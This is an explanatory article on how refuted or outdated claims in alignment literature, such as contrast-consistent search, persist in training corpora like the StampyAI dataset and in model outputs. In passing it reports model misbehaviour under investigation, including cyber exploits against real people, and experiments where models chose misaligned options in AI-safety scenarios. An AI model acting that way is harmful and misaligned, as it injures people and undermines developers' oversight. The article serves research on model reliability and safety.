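# Superseded claims in corpora used to train AI alignment research assistants

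## What a superseded claim is and how it reaches a model

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. Researchers design training methods, test models for dishonest or harmful behaviour and build safeguards around them, which is roughly how Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes its own team's work.

A superseded claim is one that later evidence, later argument or its own author has overturned or replaced, whether or not the original document is marked to show it. For example, a later experiment or proof may have refuted it, or its author may have changed their mind. The original text usually stays online unchanged. AI alignment research assistants, whether they only answer questions about the literature or run whole projects, learned much of what they know about alignment from the field's papers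 and forum posts, and some of those contain superseded claims.

### How alignment writing reaches an assistant

Superseded claims reach a model by three routes, of which pretraining is the first and broadest. Developers give a model an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next word a little better. Robert Wright points out in a book excerpt that Fortune (2026) published that nobody gives the model a dictionary at any stage, and it learns what words mean from the text alone. It also has to learn the state of a research field from the text, because nobody gives it a list of which alignment results held up.

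Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. To make an alignment specialist, a lab could fine-tune a general model on a collection of alignment papers and posts, such as the Stampy dataset. The model would then train a second time on every outdated post in the collection, and each post would make up a larger share of the training data than before.

In retrieval, a search system finds documents when someone asks a question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question, without changing the model's weights. The model therefore has the old claim in full when it answers. If the search finds a paper but misses the rebuttal, the model can use the rebuttal only if it learned it in training.

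A training cutoff is the date after which no new documents entered the training data. A model with a mid-2023 cutoff could have learned a December 2022 paper thoroughly, but its weights would contain nothing from the December 2023 paper that refuted it. Retrieval can supply the later paper without changing the weights. The cutoff matters less for older disputes. The leading models of late 2026 have had the chance to learn from both papers in this example, so the effect of training on both matters more than the cutoff.

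### What counts as superseded

Several other kinds of bad claim resemble superseded claims but need different treatment. Some, such as hoaxes and common misconceptions, were false from the start, and informed people knew it. Most careful writing on the subject argues against them. Careful writing supported a superseded claim for a while, so a filter that removes low-quality documents will keep it.

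A disputed claim has both serious defenders and serious critics. For example, researchers still argue about whether language models have beliefs, and an assistant should report that disagreement rather than side with the newest paper. A reply supersedes a claim only if the reply succeeds.

To retract a paper, a journal or the authors formally withdraw it, usually with a notice. Supersession applies to a single claim rather than a whole document. A superseded claim often appears in a paper that has not been retracted and should not be, because the data are sound and only the interpretation was wrong.

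Other claims were true when written and became outdated without being refuted. "GPT-4 is OpenAI's newest model" was correct in the spring of 2023, and adding that date makes the sentence permanently true. Adding a date does not correct a refuted result, because the result was already false when it was published.

### A refuted argument: contrast-consistent search

A language model can output a falsehood even when its internal state contains the right answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find that answer without relying on the model's output or human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both and record its activations, the numbers that its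 internal layers compute. They subtract the average activation of the "Yes" group from each activation in that group, and do the same for the "No" group, to remove the difference caused by the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Then they train a probe, a very small classifier, to turn activations into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe needs no labels because its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, rewards only coherence. Write p⁺ for the probability it gives the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. The loss for one question is

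[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to, so a probe that satisfies it should have found the truth. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Misleading prompts lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on the same model.

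A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) showed that the argument fails. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the property holds and 0 if not. If a probe outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version, the first term becomes [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. A probe that tracks whether the number of letters is even therefore gets a perfect loss. The paper's second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. It shows that for any CCS probe and any choice of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss under a corrected version of the formula.

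The theorems prove that such probes exist. They do not prove that training finds them, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiments carry a good deal of the weight. The team took film reviews, where the task is to tell positive from negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, a coin flip, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by banana and shed instead. In a less silly version the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's. (They may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched; the authors mention this themselves.)

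The inference no longer holds, because coherence is not unique to knowledge. A high score therefore does not show that a CCS probe has found the model's knowledge. The 2022 measurements still stand, since Farquhar and colleagues got similar accuracy on ordinary prompts. They also allowed that contrast pairs may still be a useful tool.

People still work on the method and its relatives. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the failed assumption that once the "Yes"/"No" difference is gone, the next most prominent feature will be knowledge. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, reworked the mathematics of CCS and found the original version near perfect on some datasets (99% on statements about cities) and near chance on others (54% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another). A newer algorithm in *Unsupervised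 Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did no better than guessing when the hidden criterion was whether a poem mentioned the sun. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the widest test so far in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Adding a character's opinion to maths problems lowered most methods' scores by more than ten percentage points, and no technique performed reliably on any of the three kinds of difficulty they tried. The 2022 reason for thinking CCS had found a model's knowledge no longer holds, and the search for a way to find that knowledge without labels is still open.

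The old claim still appears in new text. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), written nearly four years later, credits the 2022 paper with recovering "a latent truth direction without supervision", and its review of work on truth directions does not cite the challenge. The authors seem to have revised their paper since, as its listing now carries the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The warnings are also scattered across different kinds of source. Farquhar and colleagues cite doubts posted on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, the same month as the original paper, and a corpus that included papers but not forum posts would miss those.

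### A changed aim: Anthropic's interpretability team

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its former main focus, an agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, the team had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

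Lindsey gives several reasons. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that sees only text catches less. The team has also had to investigate misbehaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and it wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

The claim "Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aims to explain networks completely" was true for years but is now out of date. It is partly an expired fact and partly an aim that the team replaced. The change does not imply that networks cannot be explained completely. A team can drop a goal because something else became urgent, and urgency is much of the reason here.

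Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". Similar moves by two large teams are stronger evidence of a shift than a move by one, but others are heading in the opposite direction. The startup Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recounts a finding from Goodfire's posts that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Anthropic's own team also still studies the insides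 of models. In October 2026, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presented an improved tool for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. An assistant that took the December announcement to mean that interpretability had failed would have replaced an outdated claim with an unsupported one.

Anthropic labels some of its abandoned or finished aims in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive that gives dates and a status for each former goal. One goal, on automated attacks against its own safeguards, dates from 19 February 2026. Anthropic completed it on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. Papers and forum posts seldom come with similar labels.

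### Overtaken forecasts

Alignment writing contains many forecasts, because the urgency of a safety problem depends on how soon capable systems arrive. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. In the table, FrontierMath tests hard mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events.

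| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters, annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (December 2024), AI solves an open maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median estimate about 2054 | September 2026 |

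Events overturned the forecasts' dates and numbers, but much of the reasoning held. Todd argued in March 2025 that four things (pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time, and software that lets models act as agents) would all keep driving progress through 2028, and so far they have. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there are none. Todd's median figure of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high. An assistant that learned that old forecasts were too slow, and revised them all upwards, would get these wrong.

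A forecast can be superseded without a written rebuttal. The event happens earlier than predicted, and the correction may exist only in news stories that never mention the forecast. Either a model has to connect the two, or someone like Todd has to do so in writing.

### Knowing a claim and asserting it

In all three cases, an assistant should be able to recall the old claim. Otherwise it could not interpret the papers that build on CCS or explain what researchers expected in 2024. The problem arises when it presents the claim as current. Evidence on superseded claims therefore has to show both whether a model can recall the old claim and whether it asserts the claim as current.

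Whether a model knows what a paper claimed and whether it knows if the claim still holds need separate tests. A model asked what Burns and colleagues concluded in 2022 should repeat the superseded claim, but the same answer is wrong if the question is whether CCS finds what a model knows. A third test is to request a plan for detecting deception in a new model, without mentioning the paper or CCS, and check whether the plan treats CCS as dependable. This is the closest of the three to a research assistant's usual work, but also the hardest to score, because nothing in the request prompts the model to bring up the challenge to CCS.

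A model might explain the refutation correctly when asked about it and still build on the refuted argument when drafting a project. Showing that model the 2023 paper again would give it no new information. Another model may never have seen the paper, because it came out after the model's training cutoff or was left out of the corpus. That is a different problem and much simpler to fix, by giving the model the paper. An experiment that only counts wrong answers cannot distinguish the two problems.

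## What assembled alignment corpora record and leave out

The best-documented collections of alignment writing record a lot about each document, such as its date, authors and forum score, but almost nothing about what later happened to its claims.

### The 2022 collection

Much of this work goes back to the sixth AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams do research projects together. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered arXiv papers, Alignment Forum posts, newsletters, blogs, e-books and transcripts of talks. They started from a bibliography of safety papers compiled in early 2020 and added to it conservatively by hand to limit irrelevant documents.

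When the team counted papers by year, alignment research on arXiv seemed to be shrinking. They suspected their list had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find more. An existing model called SPECTER turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, and the classifier learned to use those numbers to tell alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cite. It performed well, including on papers from unrelated sources, so the team ran it on the papers in arXiv's AI category and kept those that scored above 75%, a cutoff they chose partly by skimming the results. With these papers added, the yearly counts grew rapidly instead of falling.

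A two-year-old reading list had given its own compilers a false picture of the field, and they noticed only because the result looked odd. The classifier fixed the problem of missing documents, but it can't help with superseded claims because it selects by topic. A refuted paper and its refutation use much the same vocabulary, so they should get similar scores.

The team hoped that others would build on the collection. They made a prototype semantic search engine, which finds documents by meaning rather than exact words, and fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on the data to write summaries. They also cautioned that their work would go out of date. According to the blog post *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a group of volunteers had started on their own search tool by September 2022. The post describes alignment as a "very fluid field of study".

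Version 1.0 of the collection, from June 2022, kept more detail about papers than its successor does. For each arXiv paper, the README (the dataset's instruction file) in *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022) lists fields for the paper's version, its dates of publication and last modification, the classifier's score and the full bibliography. A refutation nearly always cites the paper it refutes, so a reader could have used the bibliographies to find every later paper in the collection that cited a given paper, then read those to see whether any refuted it.

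### The StampyAI dataset, field by field

StampyAI, the volunteer group that runs the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, now maintains the successor. Its README, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 documents and 26 fields. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum together account for more than a third of the data, and arXiv for about a quarter, judging by the file sizes in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*. The forums' large share reflects how the field works, since about half of the people Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research, according to the LessWrong post *unintentional ai safety research*.

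Every document has an identifier, a source, a title, a list of authors, a web address, a publication date and its full text. The other fields depend on the source. A forum post can have karma (its score from readers' votes), vote and comment counts, topic tags and the date of its last edit. A paper can have an abstract, subject categories, a journal reference, a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and a comment its authors entered on arXiv. There is no field for retractions, replies or the text of comments.

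The documents in this data have dates, but the dates are in a separate column. A standard training run reads only the text column, so the model sees a date only if a developer adds it to the text or the document mentions one. The model can also get clues from the content, since a paper that discusses GPT-4, for example, can't be from 2021. But such clues give only the earliest possible date, and many forum posts on theory contain none.

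Karma is a poor measure of a post's reliability because it reflects what readers thought when they voted, and few return years later to change their votes. The number of comments doesn't show whether readers agreed with the post. A post with 80 comments may have drawn 80 people who agreed with it, or one who refuted it and 79 who discussed the refutation.

### One refuted paper in the dataset

Contrast-consistent search, the method that Burns and colleagues proposed in December 2022 for finding latent knowledge in a model, is a good test of these fields. Farquhar and colleagues refuted the argument for it a year later. StampyAI's file list shows that data was last uploaded in about November 2023, a month before the refutation came out, and in 2026 one of the dataset's maintainers still described the public copy as out of date. Anyone who downloads that copy could therefore get the original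 paper but almost certainly not the refutation. At most, they might find one of the doubts that people posted on the Alignment Forum in December 2022, which would be in a different file.

Suppose that someone ran the scraper again and both papers went in. This is what the fields would hold for the two of them.

| Field | The 2022 paper and the 2023 refutation |
|---|---|
| Source | arXiv for both |
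| Title and authors | Different titles, no author in common |
| Publication date | The refutation is a year newer |
| Date of last modification | When each entry last changed, with no record of what changed |
| Authors' comment | A note by each paper's own authors, if they left one |
| Journal reference and DOI | Where each paper appeared, if the authors entered it |
| Subject categories | Broad areas of computer science |
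| Karma, votes, number of comments | Empty, because these are for forum posts |
| Abstract and text | The refutation discusses the 2022 paper; the 2022 paper can't mention the refutation |

Only the text of the newer paper links the two. A person or program reading the older one would find no sign of the newer one. The dates show which came first, but thousands of other documents are also newer than the 2022 paper, and hardly any of them refute it.

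The dataset has a bibliography field that could have supplied the link. But O'Connell's *add loader script*, an early version of the code that loads the data, defines that field only for articles from Distill, an online machine-learning journal, and keeps only the titles of the works cited. It defines no bibliography field for arXiv papers. If this is still the case, the successor has lost the most useful link that version 1.0 had.

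### What happened to the replies

Refutations of forum posts often appear in the comments, which early versions of the data included. *cleaned ea forum data for your interest and enjoyment* describes an EA Forum scrape by Jacques Thibodeau, one of Kirchner's co-authors, that produced a table with about 21,000 columns. The table had a separate column for each piece of information at each position in each thread of nested replies, such as one for the karma of a single comment deep inside a thread.

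O'Connell left comments out when listing the dataset's fields for Hugging Face, the site that hosts it. A note in the code explains that comments are "arbitrarily nested objects", which the site's format handles badly. The dataset therefore lacks alignment research's quickest form of correction because of a formatting problem, and nobody seems to have decided that comments were worthless. The current scraper doesn't collect them either. In 2026 a maintainer listed this as a major thing to fix, and another developer had started on it.

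The same early code had a field for opinions, which came closer to a judgement on a claim than anything in the current list. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new papers for several years, often followed a summary with the summariser's opinion of the work, and the code stored that opinion separately. The newsletter is still among the dataset's sources, but the README no longer lists an opinion field. An opinion written the week a paper came out wouldn't have recorded a later refutation, but it would at least have shown a model that someone had doubts.

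Even when a collection includes replies to a paper, it can separate them from that paper. In 2019 Distill published a set of critiques of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, together with the authors' responses. The 2022 code repository *alignment research dataset* stores these as separate files, a few of them twice under slightly different names. The folder doesn't contain the original paper, which its authors had posted on arXiv. File names connect most of the critiques to it. A model that trains on the critique "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too" and on the original paper, perhaps millions of documents apart, has to infer that one answers the other.

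### Edits, removals and warnings

Forum authors who change their minds often add a note at the top of the old post. This is the best kind of correction for a language model, because the warning and the claim are in the same text. But a scraped copy keeps the wording the post had on the day of the scrape, so a copy from 2023 contains the original claim without a note added in 2024.

The README for StampyAI's *alignment research dataset* describes a scraper that skips any item it has already processed and a database that can accept a modified version of an article it already holds, so the code makes some allowance for edits. But an edit reaches the public copy only when someone runs the scraper again and uploads the result.

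A clean-up script marks forum posts as invalid and removes them from the search index if they lack the required topic tags. The documented test is whether a post is on topic, so a correctly tagged post about interpretability stays in the index even if its claims have been refuted. Removing it might be the wrong response anyway, because an assistant should still be able to recall the old claim.

*AI Alignment Research Dataset* warns people who train models on the data that LessWrong posts have "overweighted content on doom and existential risk". The README has no similar warning about outdated content. A developer could fix the balance of topics by using fewer LessWrong posts, but every superseded claim in the remaining posts would still be unmarked.

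### Who uses these collections

The clearest use is the chatbot on AISafety.info, which retrieves text from the StampyAI dataset. A program cuts each document into pieces of fixed size, finds the pieces closest in meaning to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. The chatbot's developers planned regular updates to add newer material, but new documents don't replace old ones, and the search doesn't take dates into account. If a user asks whether contrast-consistent search reveals what a model knows, the 2022 paper is about as close in meaning to the question as its refutation.

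Cutting documents into pieces can also separate a correction from the claim it corrects. If an author has added a correction at the top of a long post, the search may return only the piece containing the claim. The links help because a user who follows one will see the current version of the post. The developers also invite users to suggest sources for removal.

A second use of the StampyAI dataset is labeled_alignment_discourse_v1, a set of labelled documents that Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research published on Hugging Face in a collection named *Self-Fulfilling Model Organisms*. It combines StampyAI rows with LessWrong posts from another source and ordinary web pages. Each row has an identifier, a source, the text and three labels for what the document is about, its attitude to alignment and whether a filter should catch it. No label records whether the document's claims still hold. The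 set also has no date column, so anyone who trains on it would have to go back to the original data for the publication dates that StampyAI collected.

A newcomer to AI safety built a third resource in 2026, a database of close to 4,000 safety papers published since 2020. They found about 350 papers, collected the roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude pick out and read the ones on AI safety. Claude summarized each paper, recorded its year and authors, tagged it, and scored it for novelty, applicability and the computing power it needs. An AI with a research problem is meant to take in all the summaries at once and decide which papers to read in full. The builder used citations to choose the papers, but doesn't describe any field for whether a result held up. Lacking one could matter more here than in a collection of full texts. A good summary of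 the 2022 paper would report its conclusion that contrast-consistent search finds a model's knowledge, and an AI that read only the summary would miss the caveats as well as the refutation.

The builder acknowledges that selecting by citation leaves out most blog and forum posts, and has begun to add them, starting from the StampyAI code. That code's weaknesses may therefore carry over into newer tools.

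Newer research agents may not use a fixed collection. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which four "librarian" agents first write a shared survey of earlier methods. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel on the same alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each reads the survey and does a new web search before choosing what to try. These agents can find a refutation published only a week earlier, but what they find depends on the search results and on which methods Opus 4.8 is already inclined to look up.

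### What the leading laboratories train on

It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind train their models on the StampyAI dataset. They may not need to, because the forums, blogs and arXiv are all on the open web, and general web data contains plenty of writing about AI.

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on ordinary web text and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed documents about AI. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, but only some of those are alignment research, since the list was also meant to catch science fiction about evil computers and general discussion of AI. The team then gave the models scenarios based on articles about AI safety, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. The model trained on unfiltered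 text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. The experiment measured how the models predict an AI assistant will behave, not whether they treat a particular research result as true. But it does show that writing about AI can influence a model without anyone assembling a special corpus.

The web version of a post may contain more useful information than the curated one, because a crawler that saves a forum page can also save the date and the comments, including any that refute the post. The date and comments may still be lost when the developer extracts the text, since many extraction tools remove anything that doesn't look like the main article. Laboratories don't publish enough about their data for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

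### Recording how researchers change their minds

All of these collections consist of finished documents. Soon after the 2022 collection appeared, a software engineer proposed that alignment researchers also record how they work, so that future models could learn to do research by imitating the process. The recordings could include the edit histories of shared documents, messages, meetings, keystrokes, video of researchers' screens and spoken commentary. A model given a half-finished draft could learn to predict what the author would delete or add next. The engineer knew of nobody collecting such data for this purpose.

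Edit histories would show how a claim came to be dropped, which papers don't, although the proposal wasn't about superseded claims. In a shared document, a colleague may comment that an experiment has a flaw, and the author may then delete the conclusion that depended on it. The history would contain the old claim, the objection and the deletion, in order. A model could learn from many such cases how to recognize a failed claim and what a researcher should do about it.

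Drafts contain far more abandoned claims than published papers do. If a developer trained a model on old drafts as separate documents, the training data would contain many discarded ideas with nothing to show that the authors had discarded them. To prevent this, the data would have to preserve the order of the edits. Edit histories also end at publication, so they would include mistakes a team caught itself but not a refutation another team published a year later.

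Some types of recording are much more burdensome than others. Document histories already exist, and saving them takes little effort. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating an hour of normal work would add 10 to 20% to the time it takes. Recording screens and keystrokes is more intrusive, and the engineer who proposed it expected some researchers to refuse. A central store of such recordings would also be a target for hackers, and a model trained on them might reveal private conversations or unpublished research.

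## Theory: why learning to predict text need not favour the newest claim

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so it favours true or recent claims only where those are also the claims people write most often. A superseded claim can therefore survive training if most of the documents about it predate the refutation.

### What the training objective rewards

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the model's penalty. If the model gave the token a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.69. If it gave the token a 1% chance, the penalty is 4.6. The average penalty over the training text is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models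 Hallucinate*, write as

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

Here p is the distribution of the training text, p̂ is the model's own distribution, and E is an average. The formula has no term for truth and none for dates. A standard identity, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) writes out, shows which model gets the lowest loss:

cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p ‖ p̂)

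H(p) is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable it is, and it is the same for every model. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the ideal predictor reproduces the frequencies in the training text.

The same result holds for a single claim. Suppose that in some context a fraction f of documents assert the claim and the rest deny it. A model that asserts it with probability q has an average loss of

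−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

and this is lowest at q = f. If 70% of the documents assert the claim, the ideal predictor asserts it 70% of the time, whether or not it is true.

Real models fall short of this ideal because matching the text exactly would take too much data. But Kalai and colleagues explain why training pushes models toward it. If a model were consistently overconfident, scaling its probabilities down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the overconfidence. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

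### A worked example with dates

Suppose a corpus contains 120 documents that take a side on some claim, and a refutation came out between 2022 and 2026. The numbers are invented.

| Year | Documents | Assert the claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| 2026 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Both | 120 | 87 | 72.5% |

If nothing in the documents or the prompt gives away the year, the ideal predictor asserts the claim 72.5% of the time, although most of the recent documents reject it. The general formula is a mixture over years:

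P(assert | context) = Σ P(year | context) × P(assert | year, context)

Without dates, the weights are the years' shares of the corpus, so the answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 72.5%. If the model has learned which documents come from which year and the prompt gives the date as 2026, then 2026 gets all the weight and the answer is 20%. If the prompt leaves the two years equally likely, the answer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%.

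The prompt has to make a 2026 date more than 57% likely before the predictor denies the claim more often than it asserts it. Enough new writing would have the same effect. With no dates at all, the corpus would need more than 120 documents from 2026, instead of 30, to bring the probability of asserting the claim below one half. A refutation can therefore outweigh the old claim by volume alone if it leads to a lot of new writing, but not if it persuades people to drop the subject.

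These figures are probabilities, and developers often set a model to give its most likely answer. Such a model would always assert the claim at 72.5%, or even at 55%.

A date in the training text helps only if the prompt also supplies or implies one. A model that trained on all 120 documents with the year at the top of each would have learned both the 90% and the 20%, but an undated question wouldn't tell it which to use. (Researchers have tested date tags of this kind directly.)

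Specifying a date also elicits only what people were saying at the time. In this example, the 2026 answer is better because writers in 2026 knew about the refutation. If the refutation had come out in December 2026, nearly all of that year's documents would still assert the old claim, and a model that reproduced them faithfully would repeat it.

### How closely real models follow the frequencies

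The clearest test is in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), which trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, a little more than the 50% that frequency alone predicts. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the answers. When solutions following the false rule made up 60% of the data, the model preferred them in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it preferred them in 90%.

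A superseded research claim resembles the consistent rule more than it resembles random errors, because the papers that accept it repeat the same argument and draw compatible conclusions. But the experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters doing school mathematics, and the models did somewhat favour the truth over one false rule of a different design. The first version of the paper also made a claim that is now superseded, that models favour truth because truth is easier to compress. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the experiments as evidence for that claim, though the title still suggests it.

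Fine-tuning experiments show a similar pattern. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models trained on conflicting answers to the same questions gave the two answers nearly equal probability, for example 0.43 and 0.41 for GPT-2 XL. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) changed only how often the training text linked each of two candidates to an institution. More exposure shifted the models' preference in the expected direction in all nine combinations of model and random seed, but the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama. Frequency therefore affects which answer a model prefers, but the formula poorly predicts the size of the effect in a particular model.

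### Imitative falsehoods

An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term and a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

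The best model tested on TruthfulQA gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were getting better at reproducing what people write. To check that odd phrasing wasn't the cause, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those questions.

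Later models do much better on the original questions too. In January 2025 the test's creators released a two-choice version in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* and judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human level. They also reported that larger models no longer seemed to do worse, even with only pretraining. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, found across 63 such models that scores fell with model size up to a turning point and then rose. The turning points were all at 7 billion parameters or below, so they don't explain why the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did so badly in 2021.

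Some of the high scores may come from clues in the wording of the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in the two-choice version, where six surface features of the answers, mostly the number of negations, were enough to get 68.9%. The 58% from 2021 doesn't have this problem, because people graded answers that the model wrote itself.

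The improvement is compatible with the frequency argument. Many web pages ask whether breaking a mirror brings bad luck and explain that it doesn't, so a better predictor may have learned that the correct answer usually follows such a direct question. A refuted alignment claim may have only one refutation and a few papers that cite that refutation. A good score on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence that a model will handle superseded claims well. Questions whose answers change also seem harder in general. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that models across several languages did worse on time-dependent questions than on questions about universal knowledge.

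### Inferring the date from style and vocabulary

A model may be able to tell roughly when an undated document was written. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of research on questions about time, traces methods for dating documents by their vocabulary back to 2005. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes an internal representation of historical era in language models, which it separates from writing style. Its style samples, which run from "Old" to "Modern", are much further apart in time than documents from 2022 and 2026, but alignment vocabulary changes fast. A model could therefore learn that documents that sound like 2022 assert a claim and those that sound like 2026 deny it.

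When someone asks a question, though, any clues about the date have to come from the prompt, and "Does contrast-consistent search find what a model knows?" contains none. Llama 2 had a training cutoff of September 2022, yet when asked for Japan's prime minister, its 7-billion-parameter version favoured Suga, who had left office in 2021. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) got the right answer by adjusting the model's internal activations towards 2022, so the model had learned the newer fact but didn't use it by default. A model may also default to the wrong date, since *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge of a source often ends at a very different date from the cutoff its developer reports.

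Even an explicit date helps less than the formula predicts. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to take place. The correct answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because it was also trained on text about the postponement. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about medical guidelines that had changed. When the question named the year of the current guideline, GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1%. When the question named the older guideline's year, the models' accuracy was between a quarter and just over half of what it was with the current guideline's year.

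The 70.7% is encouraging because it shows that models can favour a newer claim even when the older one has had years longer to accumulate citations. But the models' accuracy declined steadily as guidelines got more recent, instead of dropping at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because other documents cite the older guidelines more, which is the frequency argument again.

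Models' internal states also carry some information about which facts go out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes on six models to predict whether a fact had changed since the training cutoff. Given one fact that had changed and one that hadn't, the probes ranked the changed one higher 80 to 93% of the time, while methods that look for uncertainty did little better than chance. Most of the facts were about who holds a job, such as coach or head of government, which people expect to change in a way they don't expect of a theorem or an experimental result. The models also still gave outdated names, so the signal doesn't correct the answer by itself.

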